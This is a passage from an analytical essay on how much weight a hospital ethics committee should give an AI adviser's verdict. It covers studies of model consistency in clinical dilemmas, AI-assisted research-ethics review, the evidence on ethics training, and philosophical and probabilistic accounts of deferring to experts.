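Newer models also commit firmly to one answer. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, and gave them to 25 US physicians and 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option. In 82 percent of cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent where the physicians were divided. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99 percent of the answers still recommended one of the options.

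The models' explanations were more balanced than their verdicts and usually mentioned values on both sides. A committee that read the whole answer would therefore learn that the case had two sides, but probably not that they were closely matched.

The study also estimates how much weight each physician or model gives to autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. An option gets +1 for each value it promotes, −1 for each it violates and 0 otherwise. The researchers subtract one option's marks from the other's and look for the four weights that best predict the choices:

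log-odds of choosing the first option = (w₁ × d₁) + (w₂ × d₂) + (w₃ × d₃) + (w₄ × d₄)

Here each *d* is the difference between the two options' marks on one value, and each *w* is the weight of that value. Suppose stopping ventilation scores two marks higher than continuing on nonmaleficence, one mark lower on beneficence and the same on the rest. A doctor who gives nonmaleficence a weight of 0.8 and beneficence a weight of 1.0 has log-odds of 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6, or about a 65 percent chance of choosing to stop.

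The researchers then converted the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent. Ninety-five percent of individual physicians fell within a certain distance of the physicians' combined profile, and so did eight of the 12 models. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a share of 6 to 13 percent, compared with the physicians' 44 percent.

The conversion exaggerates this gap because it is exponential, so a difference of 0.5 between two weights becomes a ratio of almost seven to one between the shares. The results also depend on who marks the options. When other physicians marked them again, mostly the same models remained furthest from the physicians, but only six of the 12 kept the same top value. The study is therefore better evidence that some models have unusual priorities than of exactly what those priorities are.

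A hospital that bought one of the unusual models might get an adviser that gives less weight to patients' wishes than its own doctors do. In the ventilator case, that could mean discounting what each child remembers the patient saying. A model within the physicians' range could still be wrong, since it may only resemble one opinionated doctor. But patients who dislike one doctor's priorities can often see another, while a hospital's AI would apply the same priorities to every case.

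The answer also depends on which model is used. In Mitsuyama and colleagues' 60 cases, ten of them about research ethics, two models gave opposite answers in 21 percent of comparisons. The small Llama 3 model endorsed the proposed action in 17 percent of its answers, compared with 39 to 44 percent for the other four models.

### AI reviewers for research proposals

The argument for AI in research ethics starts with the inconsistency of ethics boards. Studies cited in *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) found that boards vary widely in how they interpret regulations and judge ethical issues. One board may send a study to a full meeting while another exempts a very similar study from review. Few boards can search their past decisions, so a board may contradict itself without noticing.

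Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a language model adapted to each board. A developer would first train it on regulations and research ethics literature, then on the board's own policies, past submissions, decision letters and minutes. The model could also look up these documents while answering. It would do four jobs:

- screen new applications for missing information and suggest the level of review
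- write a preliminary report with relevant precedents and a tentative assessment of risks and benefits
- compare the board's proposed decisions with its earlier ones
- answer members' questions during meetings

The board would still make the difficult judgments and the final decision.

Training a model on an ethics board's past decisions could make that board more consistent, but it wouldn't necessarily bring different boards closer together, because a lenient board's files would produce a lenient model. Some variation is reasonable, since an acceptable way of seeking consent in one community may not work in another. But if two similar hospitals treat the same study differently for no good reason, models trained on each hospital's past decisions would preserve the difference.

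Hardly any published research compares AI reviews with the decisions of institutional review boards (IRBs). Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, discuss a study in which Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave three chatbots ten IRB scenarios. The chatbots identified vulnerable participants and conflicts of interest, but their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and the researchers did not rate the quality of the answers. Hosseini and colleagues cite no figure for how often an AI agreed with a board on the same applications, and they found no published test of the custom chatbots already offered for IRB review.

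*Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the most ambitious system so far, built in Shanghai. One part checks low-risk studies against rules drawn from regulations. The other simulates a full committee, in which several AI "experts" debate a proposal in front of an AI secretary. Privacy limits access to real review files, so the team trained the underlying model on 41,218 questions that another language model had generated from ethics books, papers and regulations. The team reports that the system produces better assessments than general-purpose models. This helps someone choosing between AI systems, but it doesn't show whether the system reviews studies better than a human committee does.

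### Copying a committee's mistakes

Researchers who want a human standard often use a committee's decisions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) measured models against a medical board's recommendations. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest checking an IRB model against the board's past decisions. This is a sensible first test, because if a model disagreed with an experienced board half the time, the disagreement would need a good explanation. But any score based on agreement with experts also rewards a model for repeating their mistakes.

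Suppose a board decided 100 applications and got 15 wrong. One AI copies every decision, while another corrects 12 of the mistakes but makes two new ones.

| | Agrees with the board | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI that copies the board | 100 | 85 |
| AI that corrects most mistakes | 86 | 95 |

A hospital that chose the system that agreed most often with its board would buy the worse one. Further training could then make the better system worse, because the proposal has the AI learn from differences between its recommendations and the board's final decisions. If the board has long overlooked risks to a particular group, an AI that flagged them would learn to stop. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recognize that past reviews may contain such oversights and recommend audits for bias.

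Agreement between the board and the AI is even less informative when members see the AI's recommendation before voting. They may follow it because it sounds authoritative, and the rising agreement would then look like improvement in the AI. A fairer test would hide the AI's recommendation until the board had decided. Outside reviewers could then examine only the cases where the board and the AI differed, without knowing which decision was the AI's.

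### Which tasks a committee can check

The best evidence for AI in research review comes from tasks where the answer is in a document. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, three systems used 32 set questions to compare the information sheets for six clinical trials with the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority. Two reviewers who didn't know which system had written each response rated 78 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses as very good, compared with 57 percent for ChatGPT-4o and 45 percent for Microsoft Copilot. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* used GPT-4.1 to check whether consent forms let researchers reuse participants' data. GPT-4.1 averaged about 82 percent accuracy, measured against experts who also co-wrote the study.

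Even 82 percent is too low for a committee to stop reading the forms, but the committee can at least measure this figure. Performance on other tasks is progressively harder to measure.

| Task | How a committee could check the AI |
|---|---|
| Find a missing consent item | Compare the form with the list of required items |
| Find a contradiction between the research plan and the consent form | Read the two passages together |
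| Say whether a form permits reuse of data | Ask trained reviewers, who may differ over vague wording |
| Choose the level of review | Apply the regulations, although boards differ over what counts as minimal risk |
| Find relevant precedents | Confirm that the decisions exist, then judge whether the cases are similar enough |
| Predict harm to participants | Follow what happens, which is possible only if the study goes ahead |
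| Decide whether the benefits justify the risks | Examine the reasons, because there is no separate record of the right answer |

Even in the first task, the problems an AI reports are easier to check than the problems it misses. If it reports that a form fails to tell participants they may withdraw, a board member can confirm this in a minute, but someone has to read the whole form to find an omission the AI overlooked. A board could measure how often the AI misses problems by deleting required items from 50 old consent forms, or planting contradictions in them, and counting how many the AI finds.

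Testers can't plant a wrong answer as cleanly when the question is whether to allow a study. Suppose a drug trial would cause serious bleeding in one of every 200 volunteers and might lead to a better treatment for a painful but not fatal disease. Two boards could accept every number and still disagree about whether to allow it. For many social studies they wouldn't have numbers, because the main risk may be to a participant's reputation. If testers raised the risk until everyone agreed that the trial was unacceptable, they would learn only whether the AI can recognize a terrible study, which the board could do without help.

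## What brief ethics training does for a committee

Premise 2 compares the AI with the committee, so it depends on how good the committee's own judgment is, and premise 3 depends on how well the committee can judge the AI. In the ventilator case, six of the seven members have taken a one-day ethics course. This is realistic, since many people who advise on real cases have had no formal training.

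### How much training members have

In *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals and questioned the person most involved in ethics work at each one that took part. On average, 8.0 percent of the people who advised on cases had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. Another 40.3 percent had learned under the direct supervision of an experienced colleague, and 41.3 percent without formal supervision. The share with a fellowship or degree was 5 percent in 2000, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

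Most members also get little practice. The median ethics service handled three cases in a year, and the median was one at hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, which make up half of the country's general hospitals. Members seldom find out whether their advice was any good, because only 19.1 percent of hospitals with an active service formally evaluated its work, down from 28 percent in 2000.

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) sets voluntary standards for healthcare ethics consultation. A 2024 draft of its *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed* calls for every member of a consultation team to have basic knowledge of many subjects, including moral theories, health law, surrogate decisions and end-of-life care. "Basic" means a general understanding, which members can get from a one-week course, conferences, a journal club or reading on their own. At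 least one person on the team needs advanced knowledge of each subject. Under this standard, the six beginners on the ventilator committee would probably need more than their one day of training, but they wouldn't need to become ethicists. The draft also drops support for using a whole committee in ordinary consultations. It recommends small teams or single consultants instead, and keeps the full committee for cases such as disputes about a patient who has nobody to speak for them.

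A person can also earn a credential, HEC-C, which ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* describes as "affirming basic competence". It requires a bachelor's degree, 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in four years and a pass in a 110-question exam, according to a Baylor College of Medicine blog. Someone at a hospital with three cases a year would struggle to collect 400 hours. *One Letter Apart*, by Ellen Fox, who led the hospital survey, reports that the program's directory listed 1,010 people in August 2026. Her team had earlier estimated that about 27,000 people advise on cases in US hospitals. If that estimate still holds, about one in 27 is certified.

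The main international statement on research ethics committees is the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki. Its 2024 revision requires that a committee's members and staff "collectively" have adequate education, training, qualifications and diversity for the research they review. It specifies no hours or syllabus, so a committee with one expert and several beginners might comply. Requirements vary in practice. One US university board gives new members 10 hours of instruction on top of online modules, according to *Educating IRB members in 10 hours or more*. In *Evaluating research ethics committees in Vietnam and Laos*, 13 of the 17 committees that answered the question required members to take an ethics course. About 70 percent of the boards in *Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia* gave members regular continuing education.

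Lack of training matters more where a committee's decisions are binding. Israeli law lets hospital ethics committees authorize treatment against a competent patient's wishes in defined circumstances. *From statutory mandate to institutional integration* (Paz, Peled-Raz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55 percent of members had received no ethics training. Its regional breakdown seems to count institutions instead of members, and 21 of 46 reported training. The training gap is large by either count.

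### What ethics courses have been shown to change

An ethics course might help committee members reach better verdicts, notice relevant considerations, or judge an adviser, and it might do one of these without the others. For example, a member might learn to ask whether a patient ever discussed life support but still be unable to tell whether an AI's recommendation is sound.

Many evaluations measure knowledge, which is easier to measure than judgment. Ghimire, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge*, gave members of 11 research ethics committees in Nepal a two-day course, with a 38-item questionnaire before and after. A questionnaire like this can show whether members learned the rules on informed consent, but not whether they would apply them well to a study with a confusing consent form and a persuasive lead researcher.

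Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many evaluations, found that ethics training helps on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 evaluations and found a modest average benefit of about 0.4 standard deviations. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts, Medeiros and colleagues, 2017) covered 66 studies with about 10,000 participants and found an average benefit of about 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.5 moves an average person above 69 percent of the untrained group. The 2009 analysis found larger gains from separate seminars in which participants worked through cases than from ethics lessons inserted into other courses.

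These gains are in scores on tests that measured different things, from factual knowledge to moral reasoning. One common measure, the Defining Issues Test, presents a dilemma and asks people to rank considerations by importance. Its main score depends on how highly they rank considerations of principle, not on what they think the person in the dilemma should do, so two members who disagreed about stopping ventilation could get the same score. The participants were also mostly students and scientists. A semester-long course may do more than a single day of training.

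### Whether training improves verdicts

Brief instruction can change people's ethical judgments. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, had the option to watch a video, and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group.

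The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. In a follow-up with other classes, the share fell from 51 to 42 percent. An hour or two of teaching thus changed what some students bought.

The receipts don't show whether the students' new verdicts were better. A reader who thinks factory farming is wrong will say they were, and one who doesn't will say the students were talked into something. The students had read an argument against eating meat, and their opinions moved toward its conclusion. If a hospital chose a one-day course from a teacher who favors stopping treatment early, its committee members' votes might move toward that view too, with no sign in the data that anything had gone wrong.

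Order effects allow a cleaner test, because almost nobody thinks the right answer depends on which case came first. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, participants judged whether it is acceptable to save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person, and whether it is acceptable to do so by pushing someone in front of it. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as the comparison groups'. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some of them seem to have fitted their principles to judgments that the order had influenced.

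In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to remove the effect by making some participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't help, and neither did familiarity with the dilemma, a stable earlier opinion, or self-reported expertise on the issue. These results make it hard to believe that a day's course would protect a committee from an error that persists after years of graduate study. But the experiments used short, artificial puzzles that people answered alone, so they don't show that philosophers are no better than others at ethics in general.

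Training for ethics consultants aims mainly at facilitation rather than better verdicts. ASBH teaches consultants to help the people involved understand the facts and one another's values, and it warns against recommending one option when several are acceptable. Services in the survey by Fox and colleagues recommended a single best course in 46.3 percent of cases and offered a range of acceptable ones in 49.6 percent. A well-trained committee might therefore answer the ventilator question with two acceptable options and a plan for talking to the children.

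### Noticing considerations

A short course is more likely to help members notice what matters. A member who has learned that hospitals look for a legally authorized surrogate will ask who that is, and asking may be enough to change the case.

The skill may not last, however. Hébert and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring the Ethical Sensitivity of Medical Students*, asked students in all four years at the University of Toronto to list the ethical issues in four short clinical cases. Second-year students listed more issues than first-year students, but fourth-year students listed fewer than either. The study compared different students at one time, so the classes may have differed to begin with. Students may also have come to see some ethical questions as routine medicine after two years on the wards. If so, committee members who work on wards would need regular practice more than a single course.

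### Beginners and confidence

None of these studies tested whether a course makes people better at judging an adviser. The closest evidence is about how well beginners judge themselves, and it isn't encouraging.

Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence Among Beginners*, had people learn to diagnose invented diseases from patients' symptoms, telling them the right answer after each guess. Participants began with appropriately low confidence, but after only a few patients their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy, because they had built theories on very little evidence. As they saw more cases, they discovered the flaws in those theories, and their confidence leveled off while their skill slowly improved.

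Six people fresh from a one-day course may be near the peak of that curve. They also lack the feedback that brought the participants back down. Nobody tells an ethics committee the right answer, and at three cases a year even informative feedback would arrive slowly. The comparison is only suggestive, because diagnosing made-up diseases differs from weighing a patient's interests.

Overconfident members might dismiss a good AI analysis because it conflicts with a rule they learned last week, or accept a poor one because they are too sure they can recognize good advice. A one-day course is likely to teach the same four headings that an AI's analysis often uses, which are autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. A member who sees these headings neatly filled in may conclude that the analysis is expert when it has only matched the format of the course.

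### "We know little ethics, so we should defer more"

There is a gap in the argument that a committee's members know little ethics, so their vote deserves little weight, so they should follow the AI. The first step is also weaker than it seems. A modest committee may still find the argument persuasive, and modesty is usually a virtue in people who decide about ventilators.

Knowing little academic ethics is weak evidence of poor ethical judgment. An intensive care nurse with 20 years' experience may judge well without ever having used the word "nonmaleficence". If courses produce only modest gains on written tests, and philosophers are as easily swayed as other people by the order in which cases are presented, then a lack of training can't explain most of what is wrong with a committee's judgment. Kilov and colleagues found that lay raters scored philosophers' case analyses no higher than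 those of lay people.

If the members really are poor judges, they have a reason to rely less on their own vote, but not yet a reason to rely on this AI. They could instead ask their trained ethicist, call a consultant at a larger hospital, or continue ventilation for two days while someone interviews the children again. Not knowing medicine gives people no more reason to follow a doctor than a faith healer. They are right to follow the doctor because there is a system of medical schools, licensing and recorded outcomes.

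A committee with less skill in ethical reasoning also finds it harder to catch the AI's mistakes. Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that people often need the same skills to recognize a good answer as to produce one. If an AI gives bad advice in 10 of 100 cases, a committee that catches six of the mistakes will follow four bad recommendations, while a committee that catches just one will follow nine.

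A committee's lack of ethical expertise supports deferring to an AI only when the committee has evidence about the AI that doesn't depend on the members' own grasp of ethics. Their lack of expertise then gives them some reason to defer, because a poor judge gains more than a good one from following a better judge. If they have no such evidence, they are guessing, and should be as modest about their opinion of the AI as they are about ethics.

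### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The six beginners face this problem if their trained ethicist favors continuing and the AI favors stopping. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise by people qualified to judge it, their interests and biases, and their track records.

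A novice may not be able to follow an expert argument well enough to judge it, but Goldman suggested that the novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps avoiding them, that is some evidence for the first, although the first may only be a better speaker. Smooth replies from a language model are almost no evidence, because it can answer any objection in seconds and argue either side. A model that has argued for withdrawing ventilation can argue just as fluently for continuing it if a member asks. Members should look for claims they can check, such as a statement that the hospital's policy requires a second neurological exam.

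Agreement among experts helps only if the experts are somewhat independent of each other. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, so the agreement of ten thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's own word. Different AI models are more independent than that, but their shared training text can still give them the same mistakes. Agreement from an ethicist who hasn't seen the AI's answer is therefore better evidence for the committee than agreement from a second chatbot.

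Credentials are the usual form of outside assessment, but even for humans they can confuse the people who rely on them. Fox describes a newer credential, HCEC-C, that requires no initial practice hours and whose only identified assessments are open-book course exams. A hospital manager could easily mistake it for HEC-C, which differs by one letter. For AI systems, a committee may have little more than the vendor's marketing and a few published studies, often of models the vendor has since replaced.

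Interests are easier to investigate. The ventilator and the ethicist both cost money, so a hospital might prefer a cheap adviser that recommends stopping ventilation. The AI company wants the hospital to renew its contract. The committee members can find out who chose the system, who wrote its standing instructions and whether those instructions mention costs. They should ask similar questions about the ethicist, whom the hospital also pays.

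Goldman thought track records were the most promising evidence of expertise. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculations but can see whether an eclipse happens on the day the astronomer predicted. If the predictions keep coming true, the novice has good evidence of expertise without understanding the method. A committee can check parts of an AI's ethical analysis in the same way. It can record whether the AI's statements of law were correct, whether the documents the AI cited exist, and whether the AI's questions led to facts that changed the case.

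No observation can confirm the verdict itself. A good record on the parts the committee can check gives it a reason to trust the AI on similar parts, and some reason to think the AI is careful. It would be a mistake to automatically trust the AI to weigh a small chance of recovery against two weeks of discomfort, just as it would be a mistake to trust a lawyer with that judgment because she knew every statute on life support.

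### Using tests done by others

Seven volunteers with three cases a year can't produce useful statistics on an AI system by themselves. The obvious solution is for someone else to test it, just as someone other than the nurses verifies a hospital's heart monitors. A university group or professional body could test a system on hundreds of cases and publish the results.

The committee would still have to judge the test, but that requires different knowledge than judging the ventilator case does. Fox points out that people can assess a certification program by general standards without specialized knowledge of clinical ethics. Most of those standards also apply to tests of AI.

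| What to ask about a human credential | What to ask about a test of an AI |
|---|---|
| Did an independent body accredit it? | Did someone other than the vendor run the test? |
| Is the exam separate from the required course? | Did the testers keep the cases out of the AI's training? |
| Did its designers study what the job involves? | Do the cases resemble this committee's cases, including the clutter? |
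| Did experts set a passing score by a formal method? | Did the testers decide beforehand how good is good enough, and compared with whom? |
| Does it require practice? | Has anyone tried the system with a working committee? |
| Can the public see who runs it? | Can the public see who chose the reference answers? |
| Must holders renew it through practice or another exam? | Does someone repeat the test when the vendor updates the model? |

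Members don't need moral theory to ask these questions, but they do need some familiarity with how tests work to answer them. They also need to know which part of the analysis the test covered. A report that an AI found 95 percent of missing consent items is a good reason to rely on it to check consent forms, but almost no reason to rely on its verdict on a risky trial.

Relying on testers raises Goldman's problem again, since the committee must now decide which testers to trust. That is easier than judging the AI case by case, because a few testers can serve thousands of hospitals, critics can examine their methods in public, and a tester caught exaggerating loses business.

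A hospital could also directly train the neglected skill of finding mistakes in an AI's analysis. It could take twelve AI analyses of old cases and plant one mistake in each of six, such as naming the wrong legal decision-maker or leaving out a signed refusal. Members would look for the mistakes before and after the course. The hospital should count the sound analyses they reject as well as the flawed ones they accept, because a member who rejected every analysis would reject all the flawed ones. If members still miss most of the planted mistakes after the course, their review of the AI offers little protection.

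Paying for this training may be a problem. Relias Media's *Data Show Larger-Than-Expected Market for Ethics Consultation Training* reports an estimate by Fox's team that about 62,000 people in US hospitals would benefit from basic training in ethics consultation, more than twice the number who do it. Respondents at about a fifth of hospitals said their hospital wouldn't pay anything for training in the next two years.

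### What members know without a course

Members with little ethics training may still know things about the ventilator case that neither the ethicist nor the AI does. A night nurse may know that the son visits every evening and that the daughter hadn't spoken to the patient for three years, so the son's memories of the patient are more recent. A chaplain may know what the patient's congregation teaches about ending treatment and whether the patient agreed.

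Professional standards treat local knowledge as part of competence. ASBH lists local context and the beliefs of the local community as core knowledge, alongside ethical theory and law, and the Declaration of Helsinki requires research ethics committees to be familiar with local circumstances. Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University explains in 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理* ("AI and Ethics"), that the ability to control risk varies even among China's top-tier hospitals, so a study plan that protects participants at a leading hospital may not protect them elsewhere. An AI that reads only the plan could approve it for both kinds of hospital.

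Committee members who work in the hospital don't necessarily know the patient firsthand. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, 93.2 percent of ethics consultation services often or always read the patient's chart, but only 70.0 percent often or always spoke privately with patients or family members, and 63.1 percent often or always observed the patient directly. A committee that votes from the chart alone gives up much of its advantage over a machine that can read the same chart faster. Familiarity can also mislead. Staff worn out by months of conflict with a family may describe the patient's prospects more bleakly than the neurologist would.

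Members can tell the AI most of what they know, provided privacy rules allow it and they realize that it matters. The nurse may think of the daughter's three-year absence as gossip until someone asks how each child knows what the patient wanted. An AI can be good at producing such questions, which the members can then answer. If the AI recommended stopping before it had the nurse's information, it was judging a case in which the children knew the patient equally well. The committee should give it the corrected case before giving that recommendation any weight.

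## How much weight the AI's verdict should carry

Suppose the AI judges cases like the ventilator patient's better than the committee does, and the committee has good evidence of this. Premise 4 then requires the committee to give the AI's verdict more weight, but doesn't specify how much. If the AI counts as a slightly better eighth member, the 5 to 2 vote for continuing ventilation stands. If it counts for more than all seven members together, the committee should advise stopping.

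### Preemption and the track-record argument

Preemption is the view that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons instead of joining them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed it for authorities on what to do, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended it to authorities on what to believe. In her *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), someone is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. She accepts that a GPS can be an authority, and she also applies the account to moral beliefs.

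The main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which Raz illustrated with decisions about selling shares. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and the committee in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are then right in 56 cases, only the AI in 24, only the committee in 14, and neither in 6. A committee that always follows the AI is right 80 times. If it instead keeps its own verdict in half of the 38 disagreements, picked at random, it is right only 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 times. It does worse because the AI is more likely to be right in a typical disagreement.

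The argument works if the committee has no evidence about which disagreements come from the AI's mistakes. But it often has some, such as the size of its majority or a fact the AI never received. A driver who sees that the bridge ahead is closed should ignore the GPS, however good its record. A defender of preemption can reply that the GPS was never an authority on that bridge, since the driver knew more about it. This reply preserves the principle but makes it less useful, because the committee must then work out in every case who is the better judge.

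The philosopher Arnon Keren accepts preemption but raises another objection to this argument for it. Keren points out that people can also suspend judgment. Someone who does so in some disagreements with an expert misses some truths but avoids some errors. Zagzebski answers that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that one should then do the same. This is a good answer if the expert admits when the evidence is inconclusive. Language models often don't, as Dickerson and colleagues showed in their kidney experiments. A committee that copied such a model would rarely suspend judgment, even when it should.

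### Lange's total evidence view

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that some AI systems could be authorities, because authority depends on having a better record, not on having beliefs. Preemption looks more attractive for AI than for human experts, since a good system in a narrow field doesn't get tired and can improve quickly. Lange still rejects preemption because three standard objections to it become stronger when the authority is an AI.

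No authority considers everything, and an AI's impressive record may lead people to assume that it has already considered their reasons. In the ventilator case, a nurse might not mention the son's nightly visits, thinking that such a capable system must already have considered the family's situation. Preemption can also keep people deferring to a bad authority. We can often tell that a human expert is unreliable from contradictions or lapses in method, but Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear warning signs. This is only partly true of language models, which do contradict themselves, though a committee usually finds out only if it asks the same question in several ways.

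Lange's remaining objection is that people who replace their own reasons with an unexplained output are left with no reasons at all. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger had already criticized Zagzebski for requiring people to replace all their earlier reasons. The problem is less obvious with a language model because it offers plenty of reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Members who have set aside their own reasons will also find it harder to notice when the AI's reasons are bad.

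Lange proposes a total evidence view instead, on which the AI's output is one reason to weigh together with the user's own. Users should withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved reliable
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider

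If none of the four conditions applies, the user should defer. The view is therefore more deferential than its name suggests, and for an AI with a well-established advantage it works much like the default rule. But Lange requires such an AI to have sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when one of the conditions applies. Lange thinks few current systems meet these requirements, and that medical imaging systems with a narrow purpose and rigorous clinical testing come close.

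### How often the four conditions hold in ethics

The AI's verdict on a hard moral question is almost always outside the domain in which the AI has been tested. Doctors can check an imaging system's diagnosis against a later biopsy, but there is no such test for a verdict on whether to stop a patient's ventilation. A committee may still have reason to defer to the AI on the parts of its analysis that testers can check.

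Models differ in whether they show bias or recurring error, and a committee can check a model for these by changing the order of the options or who tells the story. If the model passes every check on a given case, this condition gives no reason to withhold deference.

Two models that disagree are easy to find, but it is unclear whether either qualifies as an authority. The condition is also easy to abuse. Five members who dislike a recommendation to stop could keep consulting other models until one recommended continuing, then announce that the authorities disagree. To prevent this, the committee should choose its second adviser, human or AI, before anyone knows what the first one recommends.

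The committee will nearly always have some reason the AI didn't consider, because so much of a hospital case exists only in conversations. Lange suggests giving the AI the missing information and asking again. Suppose the nurse tells the secretary that the daughter hadn't spoken to the patient for three years, and the AI still recommends stopping after learning this. The majority can no longer dismiss the verdict by saying the AI didn't know, but they can still argue that it gave the fact too little weight.

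So at least one condition will hold for the moral verdict in nearly every hard case, and on Lange's view, the committee should then not defer to the AI. But the AI's verdict can still be evidence, like the testimony of a witness who is not an authority, and the committee has to decide how much it counts.

### Weighing the votes

A simple calculation shows what the weight of the AI's verdict depends on. It assumes that stopping and continuing are the only options, that each is equally likely to be better before anyone votes, and that the committee members and the AI are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't make the same error by another more likely. It also assumes that each committee member is right 60 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them for questions like this.

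Each vote from a member who is right 60 percent of the time multiplies the odds that their chosen option is better by 60/40 = 1.5. Opposing votes cancel, so a 5 to 2 vote to continue leaves three net votes, which multiply the odds that continuing is better by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375. The AI's "stop" multiplies the odds that stopping is better by 80/20 = 4. The combined odds are 4 to 3.375 in favor of stopping, which gives it a 54 percent chance of being the better option.

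| Vote against the AI | Chance that the AI's option is better, if the AI is right 80% of the time | The same, if the AI is right 67.5% of the time | How reliable the AI must be to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 72.7% | 58.1% | 60.0% |
| 5 to 2 | 54.2% | 38.1% | 77.1% |
| 6 to 1 | 34.5% | 21.5% | 88.4% |
| 7 to 0 | 19.0% | 10.8% | 94.5% |

On these assumptions, an AI that is right 80 percent of the time should carry about as much weight as 3.4 members. It can outweigh a three-vote majority but not a five-vote majority. Counting it as one ordinary vote would be correct only if it were no more reliable than a member.

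A seven-member committee that decided by majority vote would be right 71 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the AI. Even so, the committee should overrule the AI when at least six members disagree with it. Following the AI in all other cases would make the committee right about 82 percent of the time. If it really knew that the AI was right 80 percent of the time, it would therefore lose little by always following it.

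But no committee knows how often the AI is right. Suppose it thinks 80 percent and 55 percent are equally likely. For a single case, it should use the average of 67.5 percent, which gives the AI the weight of only 1.8 members. If the members vote 5 to 2 to continue and the AI disagrees, continuing now has a 62 percent chance of being the better choice. The AI would have to be right more than 77 percent of the time to overturn that vote, and no existing ethics test could show whether it is right 75 or 80 percent of the time.

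Premise 4 is therefore true but too weak to justify deference. A judge who is more reliable than each member deserves more weight than each member, but not necessarily more than all of them together.

### What the calculation leaves out

Members aren't equally reliable. Suppose the trained ethicist is right 75 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and the other members are as reliable as before. If the ethicist is one of the five who want to continue, the chance that stopping is better falls from 54 to 37 percent. If the ethicist is one of the other two, it rises to 70 percent. So which side the ethicist takes can matter more than whether the tally is 5 to 2 or 4 to 3.

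Reliability also varies with difficulty, which an average doesn't show. An AI that is right in 95 percent of easy cases and 65 percent of hard ones averages 80 percent if the two are equally common. Ethics committees mostly see hard cases, so 65 percent would be the relevant figure, and if members voted 5 to 2 against the AI's option, it would have only a 35 percent chance of being better. The members would presumably be less reliable in hard cases too, so their majority would count for less.

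Wrongly stopping ventilation may be worse than wrongly continuing it, because stopping usually can't be undone, while a decision to continue can be reversed next week, after more discomfort for the patient. If wrongly stopping is twice as bad, the committee should advise stopping only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be the better option. A 73 percent chance would therefore be enough, but not a 54 percent chance. Whether wrongly stopping is twice as bad or ten times as bad is itself a moral question on which the members and the AI may disagree.

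The best option may be one that nobody put to a vote. The doctors could agree on what result would lead them to stop treatment, continue for three days, and then repeat the neurological exam. A yes-or-no question doesn't ask the committee or the AI to consider such options.

Most seriously, the calculation assumes that one option is better supported, which is doubtful if the members and the AI agree on all the facts and differ only in how they weigh values.

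### Why the judges aren't independent

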